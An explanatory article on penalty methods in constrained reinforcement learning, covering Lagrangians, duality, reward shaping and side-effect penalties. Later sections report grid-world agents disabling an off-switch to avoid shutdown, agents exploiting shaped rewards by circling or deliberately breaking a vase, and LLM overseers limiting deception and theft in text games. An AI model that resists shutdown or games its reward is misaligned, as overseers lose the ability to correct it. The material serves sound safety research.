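# Penalty methods in constrained reinforcement learning and how they shift the optimum

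## What is a constraint on a policy, and what is a penalty?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software to make decisions by trial and error. The software acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Many tasks also have a limit on a second quantity, such as the time a robot spends on hazardous ground on the way to its goal, or the amount of private information a model reveals when it answers questions about private records. Constrained reinforcement learning studies how to train software under such limits.

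*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the most common approach as giving the second quantity a weight and combining it with the reward. When the quantity should be kept low, the designer subtracts the weighted term, which is called a penalty. Training then maximises reward minus penalty. The behaviour that scores best on this target usually differs from the behaviour that scores best on reward alone, as the designer intends, but it can also differ unintentionally from the best behaviour that respects the limit.

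### The constrained problem

At each step the environment is in some state $s$, and a policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each available action $a$ there. The environment pays a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on $s$ and $a$. The expected reward of a policy is its average total over many runs:

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

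The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. States, actions, transition probabilities, reward and discount factor together form a Markov decision process, or MDP.

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost $c(s,a)$, the quantity to limit, and a budget $d$, the highest expected total of it that the designer will allow. The expected cost $J_C(\pi)$ has the same formula as $J_R(\pi)$ with $c$ in place of $r$. The classic reference is Altman (1999), *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which treats a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, that optimises one of them subject to inequality constraints on the rest. In the notation of a more recent paper, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), the problem is

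$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d .$$

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) includes a small navigation task, built for its experiments, in which a policy steers through a maze. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and −0.01 for every step, which favours short routes. Each step inside a marked cell incurs a cost of 1, and the budget is 5, so a policy can pass through marked cells briefly but can't stay in them for long.

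The constraint limits an average, so a policy can satisfy $J_C(\pi) \le d$ even if a good share of its runs go well over $d$, provided that other runs stay well under. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) raises this objection for agents that must keep each separate request within its budget. An alternative is to bound the probability of going over $d$, which is a different constraint with a different best policy.

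Because the limit applies to an average over runs, the best action in one state can also depend on how often runs start in another. In an ordinary MDP, some deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, is best from every starting state. A CMDP may have no such policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right. Moving from left to right earns a reward of 1 but lowers a second total by 1. Starting on the right raises that total by 1, and its average over runs must not fall below zero. If every run starts on the left, the policy must always stay put. If half the runs start on the right, their increases offset the decreases from the other half, so the policy can move every time. If three quarters start on the left, the best policy stays put with probability 2/3.

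### Folding the limit into the reward

The bridge from constraint to penalty is the Lagrangian, a single expression that joins the objective to the constraint through a coefficient $\lambda \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

The coefficient works as an exchange rate: it states how much reward one unit of cost is worth. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual next step, which rewrites the constrained problem as

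$$\max_\pi\, \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; L(\pi,\lambda).$$

To see why this is the same problem, suppose a policy exceeds the budget. The bracket is positive, so the inner minimisation can raise $\lambda$ without limit and drive the value to minus infinity. For a policy within budget, the bracket is zero or negative, so the minimum is $J_R(\pi)$, reached at $\lambda = 0$. The outer maximisation therefore compares only the rewards of policies within budget.

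A penalty method in its simplest form drops the inner minimisation and fixes $\lambda$ at some chosen value. The term $\lambda d$ is then the same for every policy and has no effect on which one wins. What remains is the maximisation of $J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$, which is the expected total of a modified reward,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a).$$

The penalized objective no longer contains the budget. With $\lambda$ fixed, a linear penalty weights the first unit of cost the same as the hundredth, whether the budget is 5 or 500. The budget can affect the penalty only through the choice of $\lambda$, which some methods adjust during training.

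Practitioners accept this because the penalised problem is an ordinary MDP, so they can use any algorithm that maximises a reward. Girstl and colleagues illustrate this with a diagram in which the reward and the cost merge before they reach the learner, so that from the learner's side the CMDP looks like an MDP. A team with working training code can keep most of it and change the line that computes the reward.

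The constrained problem is harder to solve directly. With finitely many states and actions, it is a linear programme with one unknown for each state-action pair, and Altman covers this method as well as the Lagrangian one. The linear programme is practical for a small maze but not when the state is a camera image. With continuous states and actions, the problem is infinite-dimensional, non-convex and in general intractable to solve directly, as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) note in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. Ruling out randomised policies does not help, because even deciding whether any deterministic policy meets the constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

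A penalty is convenient, but the designer has to supply the weight $\lambda$ and usually knows the limit $d$ instead. Paternain and colleagues observe that there is no simple relation between the weight on a requirement and how well the resulting policy meets it, and that tuning the weights can be as hard as the learning problem itself. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add that the weights that bring the penalized problem close to the constrained one depend on the environment's transition probabilities, which the learner does not know at the start.

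### Two actions and three optima

A very small example is enough to show what can go wrong. There is one state and one decision. Action A pays a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1. Action B pays 0.6 and costs nothing. The budget is 0.3. A single number describes any policy here, the probability $p$ of playing A, and

$$J_R = p + 0.6\,(1-p) = 0.6 + 0.4\,p, \qquad J_C = p .$$

With no constraint, the best policy, called the *reward optimum*, plays A every time and earns a reward of 1. Its expected cost is 1, more than three times the budget.

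The *constrained optimum* is the policy with the highest reward among those within budget. Since reward rises with $p$ and the budget caps $p$ at 0.3, this policy plays A with probability 0.3 and earns $0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.72$. It has to randomise, which is typical of CMDPs. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a problem with $M$ constraints, if any policy can satisfy them, has an optimal policy that needs at most $M$ more actions than a non-randomised one. Here there is one constraint, so the policy needs only one extra action, and it mostly plays B, with just enough A to use up the budget. A designer who needed a non-randomised policy, perhaps because someone must later explain each decision, would have to settle for B alone and a reward of 0.6. The same would be true if no single run could cost more than 0.3, because every play of A costs 1.

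The *penalised optimum* is the policy that maximises reward minus penalty, so it depends on the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, action A is worth $1 - 1 = 0$ and B is still worth 0.6, so the penalised optimum always plays B. With $\lambda = 0.2$, A is worth 0.8, so the penalised optimum always plays A, as it would without the constraint.

| Policy | Probability of A | Expected reward | Expected cost |
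|---|---|---|---|
| Reward optimum | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Constrained optimum | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.3 |
| Penalised optimum, λ = 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Penalised optimum, λ = 0.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |

The *bias* of the penalised optimum is its shortfall in reward against the reward optimum. The word has its statistical sense here, a systematic displacement from a target. Write $\pi_R$, $\pi_C$ and $\pi_\lambda$ for the reward, constrained and penalised optima. Adding and subtracting $J_R(\pi_C)$ splits the bias in two:

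$$\underbrace{J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_\lambda)}_{\text{bias}} = \underbrace{J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_C)}_{\text{price of the constraint}} + \underbrace{J_R(\pi_C) - J_R(\pi_\lambda)}_{\text{penalty error}}$$

In the example, the constraint lowers the best achievable reward by $1 - 0.72 = 0.28$. The designer accepted this loss by setting the budget at 0.3, and no method that respects the budget can avoid it. The loss changes only if the budget changes; at $d = 0.5$ it would be 0.20. It is never negative, because the constrained optimum is chosen from a subset of the policies considered for the reward optimum.

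The penalty error comes from the method and is not required by the constraint. At $\lambda = 1$ it is $0.72 - 0.60 = 0.12$, and the bias is $0.28 + 0.12 = 0.40$. The policy uses none of its budget, so it misses the reward it could have earned by using it.

At $\lambda = 0.2$ the penalty error is $0.72 - 1 = -0.28$. This exactly cancels the reward given up to meet the constraint, so the bias is zero. The penalty has had no effect, and the policy runs at more than three times its budget, but anyone who looked at reward alone would conclude that the penalty had done no harm. A negative penalty error always means that the policy exceeds its budget, because the constrained optimum is by definition the highest-reward policy within the budget. The size of the bias is therefore a poor measure of a penalty's quality unless we also know how much of it comes from the constraint and how much from the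 penalty error.

The split is easier to define than to measure. In practice, we can estimate the reward and cost of the trained policy, but the reward lost to the constraint depends on the best policy within budget, which is unknown because finding it is the reason for using the penalty. Real training also falls short of the penalised optimum for reasons such as too little data. That shortfall is separate from the penalty's bias, which would remain even with a perfect optimiser.

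### Reward shaping leaves the optimum where it was

Adding a term to the reward does not always move the optimum. In *reward shaping*, a designer adds extra reward to speed up learning, typically because the real reward comes late or rarely. In the setup that Bahrpeyma (2026) describes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the learner trains on the reward plus the added term, but the designer judges it on the original reward alone, so any shift of the optimum is a fault.

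The standard example of the fault is a simulated cyclist that Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998. They rewarded it for driving toward a goal but did not punish it for driving away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) gives a numerical example in lecture slides titled *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so each trip there and back gains 1. Without discounting, the agent collects more reward by repeating this trip forever than by reaching the goal.

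Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form that avoids this. Give every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and add to each transition from $s$ to $s'$ the term

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Whatever a policy gains on entering a state, it loses on leaving. Over a whole run, these terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state (if runs end, the final state must have potential zero). Every policy's total shifts by the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change. For the cyclist, the step back now loses the 3 that the step forward gained, so circling again produces a net loss.

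In the two-action example, both actions are taken from the same state and end the run. A potential-based term therefore adds the same $-\Phi(s_0)$ to A and B, so A stays 0.4 ahead whatever $\Phi$ is. A penalty with $\lambda = 1$ subtracts 1 from A only, which puts A 0.6 behind B.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows the converse: without further assumptions about the MDP, any change to the reward that lacks the potential form, other than positive linear rescaling, may make a suboptimal policy look best. Terms that depend on the action are a clear example. *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that they do not cancel along a trajectory, so their sum depends on the whole sequence of actions. A penalty $-\lambda\,c(s,a)$ is normally a term of this kind, and it has to be, because if the cost had the potential form, every policy would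 incur the same total from a given start, and a budget would admit all of them or none.

Some shaping methods don't use the potential form. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes one, by Behboudian and colleagues, that shrinks the added term during training until only the original reward remains. This is sensible when the added term is a hint, but shrinking the penalty on A in the same way would bring back the reward optimum, which plays A every time.

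## How much reward does a penalised policy give up?

Designers can rarely work out in advance which policy maximises $J_R(\pi) - \lambda J_C(\pi)$ for a fixed coefficient $\lambda$, but they can bound the reward it gives up by comparing the optima for two different coefficients.

### A larger coefficient never raises cost or reward

Take two coefficients $\lambda_1 < \lambda_2$. Let $R_1$ and $C_1$ be the expected reward and cost of a penalised optimum for $\lambda_1$, and $R_2$ and $C_2$ those of one for $\lambda_2$. Each policy scores at least as well as the other under its own coefficient:

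$$R_1 - \lambda_1 C_1 \ge R_2 - \lambda_1 C_2, \qquad R_2 - \lambda_2 C_2 \ge R_1 - \lambda_2 C_1 .$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves $(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(C_1 - C_2) \ge 0$. Since $\lambda_2$ is larger, $C_1 \ge C_2$, so raising the coefficient never raises cost. Rearranging the inequalities separately gives

$$\lambda_1\,(C_1 - C_2) \;\le\; R_1 - R_2 \;\le\; \lambda_2\,(C_1 - C_2).$$

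The left-hand side is never negative, so reward never rises either. Between the two settings, reward falls by between $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ units for each unit that cost falls.

With $\lambda_1 = 0$ there is no penalty, and the first policy is the reward optimum $\pi_R$. The right-hand inequality then bounds the bias:

$$J_R(\pi_R) - J_R(\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi_R) - J_C(\pi_\lambda)\big).$$

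If a penalty with $\lambda = 2$ lowers the expected cost from 10 to 4, the policy loses at most 12 units of reward. The loss may be much smaller. In the two-action example at $\lambda = 1$, the bound is 1 and the actual loss is 0.4.

These results hold for exact optima, which training only approximates. If each run comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalised score, the same algebra shows that cost can rise by as much as $2\varepsilon/(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)$ when the coefficient increases from $\lambda_1$ to $\lambda_2$. A sweep over closely spaced coefficients can therefore show cost rising with the coefficient just because of training error.

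Because cost moves in one direction as the coefficient rises, a designer can search for a coefficient by bisection, raising it if the policy is over budget, lowering it if there is slack, and halving the interval each time. *Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes such a search for a neural network in which at least half the parameters must be zero. The search took two runs to bracket the target and five more to land within one percentage point of it, and each run trained the network in full.

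### Everett's theorem

The proof above uses no property of Markov decision processes. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* (Everett, 1963) applies Lagrange multipliers to arbitrary functions on arbitrary sets and proves a stronger result, which here means that a penalised optimum has the highest reward of all policies whose cost is no higher than its own.

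To prove it, take any policy $\pi$ with $J_C(\pi) \le J_C(\pi_\lambda)$. Since $\pi_\lambda$ maximises the penalised score,

$$J_R(\pi) \;\le\; J_R(\pi_\lambda) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi_\lambda) - J_C(\pi)\big) \;\le\; J_R(\pi_\lambda).$$

Every penalised optimum is also an optimum of the constrained problem whose budget equals the cost the policy incurs. The penalty coefficient sets that budget, which may differ from the one the designer had in mind. Brooks and Geoffrion (1966), in *Finding Everett's Lagrange Multipliers by Linear Programming*, state the theorem for any number of constraints, each with its own multiplier. It also holds when policies are limited to those a particular neural network can represent, as long as "optimum" means the best of those.

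Everett called the method "fail-safe", meaning that it may not find a solution to a given problem, but any solution it finds is a true one. *A Note on the "Fail-Safe" Properties of the "Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method"*, a letter to the editor of the same journal, disputed that description. It argues that in some simple nonconvex problems, the penalised problem is easy to solve for every multiplier, yet there is no apparent way to combine the solutions into even a reasonable approximation for the given budget. The two claims can both be true, because the letter concerns a budget that the method misses, and Everett's guarantee covers only those it reaches.

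The theorem also helps with a difficulty from the definition of penalty error, which depends on the unknown constrained optimum $\pi_C$. Comparing $\pi_\lambda$ with $\pi_C$ under the coefficient $\lambda$ gives

$$J_R(\pi_C) - J_R(\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi_C) - J_C(\pi_\lambda)\big) \;\le\; \lambda\,\big(d - J_C(\pi_\lambda)\big).$$

The designer can compute this bound from $\lambda$, $d$ and the policy's measured cost. With a coefficient of 2, a budget of 5 and a measured cost of 4, the policy gives up at most 2 units of reward because of the unused budget, plus any shortfall from imperfect optimisation. If that seems too little to justify another training run, the designer can stop there. If an exact optimum exceeds its budget, the right-hand side is negative, and its absolute value is the minimum reward the policy gained by exceeding the budget.

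### The shadow price of the budget

Hitting the intended budget takes a coefficient that matches what the budget is worth. Let $V(d)$ be the reward of the constrained optimum when the budget is $d$. In the two-action example, the constrained optimum plays A with probability $d$ as long as $d$ is at most 1, so

$$V(d) = 0.6 + 0.4\,d \quad (0 \le d \le 1), \qquad V(d) = 1 \quad (d > 1).$$

Each extra unit of budget adds 0.4 units of reward until the policy plays A all the time, after which more budget adds nothing. The slope of $V$ is the *shadow price* of the budget, and it equals the optimal Lagrange multiplier, so here $\lambda^* = 0.4$.

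A textbook appendix, *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization*, derives the equality for problems that the multiplier method can solve. At the optimal multiplier,

$$V(d) = J_R(\pi_C) + \lambda^*\,\big(d - J_C(\pi_C)\big),$$

where the bracket is zero because the policy uses its whole budget. Now raise $d$ slightly. The policy changes, but it already maximises the right-hand side, so a small change in it has no first-order effect. A small change in the multiplier has none either, since it multiplies a bracket equal to zero. The only remaining effect is that of $d$ itself, which is $\lambda^*$ per unit. If the constraint has slack, the shadow price is zero.

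Brooks and Geoffrion proposed computing such Lagrange multipliers by linear programming over random mixtures of candidate solutions. For A and B, the programme maximises $p_A + 0.6\,p_B$ subject to $p_A + p_B = 1$ and $p_A \le 0.3$. Its dual, a linear programme with one multiplier for each constraint, minimises $u_0 + 0.3\,u_1$ subject to $u_0 + u_1 \ge 1$, $u_0 \ge 0.6$ and $u_1 \ge 0$. The solution is $u_0 = 0.6$ and $u_1 = 0.4$, so the multiplier on the budget is again 0.4. The dual's minimum value, $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.72$, is the reward of the constrained optimum.

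A fixed coefficient gives the wrong policy if it is above or below 0.4, the reward gained per unit of cost. At $\lambda = 0.3$, each unit of cost adds 0.4 in reward and 0.3 in penalty, a net gain of 0.1, so the policy always plays A. At $\lambda = 0.5$, each unit produces a net loss of 0.1, so the policy never plays A.

| λ | Policy | Expected cost | Price of the constraint | Penalty error | Bias |
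|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | always A | 1 | 0.28 | −0.28 | 0 |
| 0.5 | always B | 0 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.40 |

These are the same two policies as at $\lambda = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 1$, with the same errors. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the bound on penalty error is $0.5 \times (0.3 - 0) = 0.15$, close to the true value of 0.12.

All coefficients below 0.4 give one policy and all those above it give another (at exactly 0.4 all policies tie). Bisection would close in on 0.4, but the policy's cost would keep jumping between 1 and 0. The same thing happens in a smooth problem from Ramirez and colleagues, where the aim is to minimise $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some limit between 0 and 1. Any coefficient under 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which breaks the limit, and any coefficient over 1 gives $x = 0$, which leaves the whole limit unused.

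The shadow price also depends on units. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises $\lambda^*$ from 0.4 to 4, although the task is the same. This is one reason that, as Ramirez and colleagues note, coefficients rarely transfer from one problem to another, whereas a budget is expressed in the units of the quantity it limits.

### Penalties that state no budget

Ramirez and colleagues criticise the use of penalties for non-negotiable requirements, but accept that a penalty may suit a soft preference. Research on side effects offers a well-developed example of the latter. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task didn't require, such as a vase that a robot breaks while crossing a room. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discuss giving an agent a general incentive against large effects on its environment, so that the designer doesn't have to list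 every object it should leave alone. They point out that this requires defining a baseline from which to measure change.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explain why they penalise side effects instead of constraining them. One agent has to cross a room quickly, and a vase stands in the shortest path. Another has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Both would do something irreversible by default, and a rule against irreversible changes would save the vase but forbid the omelette. A penalty can separate the two cases because the reward at stake differs. Suppose that the detour around the vase loses 0.1 units of reward, that the omelette is worth 10, and that breaking the vase or the eggs counts as one unit of disruption. Any penalty coefficient between 0.1 and 10 then gives the right behaviour in both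 cases. No single disruption budget works for both, because a budget of zero rules out the omelette and a budget of one unit lets the agent break the vase.

Splitting the bias into price and penalty error requires an intended constrained optimum to compare against, and without a budget $d$ there isn't one. The natural choice is to set $d$ to the level of disruption that the penalised policy causes. By Everett's theorem, the penalty error is then zero, and all of the lost reward is the price of causing less disruption. The designer has agreed to give up as much as $\lambda$ in reward for each unit of disruption avoided, but may still have chosen the wrong $\lambda$ or the wrong measure of disruption.

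### What counts as disruption

A side-effect penalty compares the state that the agent has reached, $s_t$, with a baseline state $s'_t$. The simplest measure asks whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues reject it because it reaches its maximum with the first irreversible change, after which a hundred broken vases count the same as one. Their alternative, *relative reachability*, averages over all states $s$ how much harder each has become to reach:

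$$\Delta(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s} \max\big(\mathrm{reach}(s'_t \to s) - \mathrm{reach}(s_t \to s),\; 0\big).$$

Reachability is 1 for the state the agent is already in and 0 for a state it can never get to. In the discounted version, it also decreases as the number of steps needed to reach the state increases.

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP), from Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random. For each one, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most auxiliary reward the agent could collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The cost of an action is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$, divided by their total under doing nothing:

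$$c(s,a) = \frac{\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

Turner and colleagues reason that an action with a large effect on many arbitrary goals probably also affects the designer's intended goal, even if nobody has written that goal down.

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid-world restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the customer eating the sushi counted as an irreversible change, so agents with either penalty took the dish off the belt to prevent it. An agent with no penalty mostly left it alone. If the baseline is instead the state the world would be in had the agent never acted, this incentive disappears but a different one arises. In a second grid world, an agent earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a belt,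 then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent.

Both papers end up comparing each action with doing nothing at that same step, the *stepwise inaction* baseline, so that the agent is penalised for each change only once. This baseline can still miss side effects. If an agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car adds no penalty because the outcome is compared with a crash.

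### How the coefficient changes behaviour

Turner and colleagues varied $\lambda$ in a model-free version of AUP. In one grid world, the agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, but taking the direct route means pushing a crate into a corner, which can't be undone. At low values of $\lambda$, the agent pushed the crate into the corner. At their default of 0.67, it took a longer route and still reached the goal, but above 1 it never finished the task.

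The upper limit follows from the formula for $c(s,a)$. Reaching the goal ends the run, so the agent can collect no more auxiliary reward and every $Q_i$ drops to zero. The numerator then equals the denominator, and the cost is exactly 1. The last step is therefore worth $1 - \lambda$, while doing nothing is worth 0. The preferred action changes where $\lambda$ equals the extra reward divided by the extra cost, which is $1/1$ here and $0.4/1$ in the two-action example.

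Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high coefficient and lowering it until the agent does something useful. The monotonicity result supports this for disruption as the formula measures it, but gives no assurance about harm the formula misses. Krakovna and colleagues instead tried eight values from 0.1 to 300 and kept whichever scored best on the designer's true preferences, which the agent never observed. This is a fair way to compare penalties at their best settings, but a designer who could compute that score would have little need for a side-effect penalty. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) lists the penalty's strength as one of three choices that remain hard in practice, along with the baseline and the measure.

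### Should a penalty count improvements?

AUP penalises any change in what the agent could achieve, including gains, whereas relative reachability penalises only losses. Krakovna and colleagues object that AUP's penalty can therefore hinder desirable changes more.

Turner and colleagues reply with the case of an agent about to be shut down. Compared with shutdown, disabling the off-switch increases what the agent can achieve on almost every goal, so a penalty on all change is large but a penalty on losses alone is zero. In their test, planning agents with relative reachability or a losses-only version of AUP disabled the switch, and the full version left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference in that environment with the never-acted baseline. This is a good reason to count gains when shutdown is at issue, but doing so still makes the agent give up just as many improvements.

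The version of AUP without a model failed this test too, because it looked only one step ahead. Doing nothing at the first step still leaves the agent a second chance to disable the switch, so the measured change before scaling is 1 instead of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 250 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.996. Because the measure undercounted the harm this much, the agent left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1. AUP agents stop finishing tasks in that range, so no coefficient gave a useful agent that also accepted shutdown.

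Grid worlds are tiny, and exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states. AUP has scaled to larger environments. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to four tasks in SafeLife, whose large, randomly generated environments are based on Conway's Game of Life. A single random auxiliary reward was enough to avoid many side effects, with modest overhead.

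### Bringing a limit back

In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) point out that AUP has no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a given safety target and no guarantee about how often violations occur. Their method scores each available action with several overseers, which can be small language models, and penalises the total difference between those scores and the scores of a cautious baseline action. The designer sets a target violation rate, and the method raises $\lambda$ after a violation and lowers it otherwise.

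They also prove that if every other action differs at least somewhat from the baseline in the overseers' scores, a finite coefficient exists beyond which the agent always takes the baseline action. Writing $U$ for the agent's own score of an action, $a_0$ for the baseline action and $\Delta$ for the penalty, the threshold is

$$\bar\lambda = \max_{s}\,\max_{a \ne a_0}\; \frac{U(s,a) - U(s,a_0)}{\Delta(s,a)},$$

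or zero if no action beats the baseline. This is again extra reward divided by extra cost, taken at its largest over all states and actions. If the overseers barely distinguish a harmful action from the baseline, $\Delta$ is small and the coefficient needed to stop that action is large.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games with annotations for ethical violations such as deception and theft. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the actions, and five overseers built on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked them. The results below are from ten runs of 100 steps each in the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*.

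| Setting | Violation rate | Highest λ reached | Game reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | – | 35.0 ± 8.1 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 ± 12.9 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 ± 8.3 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 ± 7.6 |
| No penalty (λ = 0) | 21.5% | – | 54.0 ± 7.3 |

The 15% target cut violations by about two fifths with no visible loss of reward, and tighter targets reduced reward progressively more. Reward at 15% was slightly higher than with no penalty. This is consistent with the monotonicity result because the gap is well within the spread between runs, and the agent maximised its own ratings of actions, which only approximate the game's reward. Overman and Bayati note that the method controls a long-run rate, which makes it poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

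## Can the right coefficient recover the constrained optimum?

In the two-action example, the policy exceeds the budget if the coefficient is below 0.4 and uses none of the budget if it is above 0.4. At exactly 0.4, solving the penalised problem gives the maximum reward possible within the budget, but doesn't identify the policy that achieves it.

### The duality gap

For any coefficient $\lambda \ge 0$, let $D(\lambda)$ be the highest value that the Lagrangian reaches over all policies:

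$$D(\lambda) = \max_\pi\; \big[\,J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

This is never less than $V(d)$, the reward of the constrained optimum. The constrained optimum is one of the policies in the maximisation, and its penalty term cannot lower its score because it stays within budget. Every coefficient therefore gives an upper bound on $V(d)$. The *duality gap* is the difference between the lowest of these bounds and $V(d)$.

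In the two-action example, always playing A scores $1 - 0.7\lambda$ and always playing B scores $0.6 + 0.3\lambda$. The bound $D(\lambda)$ is the larger of the two. It is 0.86 at $\lambda = 0.2$ and 0.90 at $\lambda = 1$, and it reaches its minimum of 0.72 at $\lambda = 0.4$, where the two lines cross. The constrained optimum also has a return of 0.72, so the gap is zero.

Randomisation makes this possible. If the designer allows only A or only B, the bounds stay the same because one of the two always attains the maximum, but the best reward within budget falls to 0.6, leaving a gap of 0.12.

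### Why the gap is zero in a CMDP

Paternain and colleagues proved that CMDPs have no duality gap if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget (Slater's condition). The theorem applies to policies that can choose any probability distribution over actions in each state.

The result is surprising at first because expected reward is not a concave function of the policy. Suppose a corridor has two doors, and a run earns a reward of 1 only by passing through both. One policy opens both doors and earns 1, and another opens neither and earns 0. A policy that averages their action probabilities opens each door with probability 1/2 and earns only 1/4.

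The proof avoids this difficulty by describing each policy by its discounted visit frequencies, also called its occupancy measure:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies,

$$J_R(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a),$$

and expected cost has the same form, so both are linear in $\rho_\pi$. With continuous states and actions, integrals replace the sums.

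The set of achievable visit frequencies is also convex, so any average of two members is in the set. An agent can average two policies by tossing a coin at the start of each run to choose which one to follow. In the corridor, this earns 1/2. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, shows that in finite problems a policy without memory can reproduce the same frequencies by setting $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')$. In the corridor, this policy opens the first door half the time and always opens the second if it gets there, because only runs of the door-opening policy reach the second door.

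$V(d)$ is therefore concave. Choosing between the constrained optima for two budgets by a fair coin toss gives a mixture whose expected cost is at most the average of the two budgets and whose expected reward is the average of the two rewards. The mixture satisfies the average budget, so the best policy for that budget must do at least as well.

A concave curve has a straight line that touches it at $d$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call the slope of that line $\lambda^*$. Then every policy satisfies

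$$J_R(\pi) \;\le\; V\big(J_C(\pi)\big) \;\le\; V(d) + \lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big).$$

Moving the last term to the left shows that no policy's Lagrangian exceeds $V(d)$ at $\lambda^*$. So $D(\lambda^*)$ is at most $V(d)$, and since it can't be lower than $V(d)$, the two are equal.

Slater's condition ensures that the touching line has a finite slope. Without it, the slope can be infinite. Suppose that an action $a$ between 0 and 1 earns reward $\sqrt a$ and incurs cost $a$, and that the budget is zero. Only $a = 0$ is within budget. For any $\lambda \ge 1/2$, the best penalised action is $a = 1/(4\lambda^2)$, and the bound is $D(\lambda) = 1/(4\lambda)$. Both approach zero as $\lambda$ increases, but neither reaches it at any finite $\lambda$.

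### Policies that a neural network can represent

A neural network can represent only some policies, and the average of two of these may not be one of them. The convexity argument then no longer applies.

Paternain and colleagues assume the network is flexible enough that, for any policy, some setting of its weights gives action probabilities that differ from the policy's by at most $\varepsilon$ in total in any state. They show that the lowest bound over network policies then differs from the true constrained optimum's reward by at most a multiple of $\varepsilon$. The multiple grows with the size of the rewards and costs and with the multiplier for a slightly tighter budget. It also grows as the discount factor approaches 1, because small errors in each action can build up over a long run.

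They tested this in a grid world where the shortest route to the goal crosses an unsafe bridge and a longer route crosses a safe one. The policy had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when they solved each penalised problem exactly. When they made the policy treat groups of neighbouring cells as one state, the gap grew with the size of the groups, and with the largest groups the agent could not learn a successful policy.

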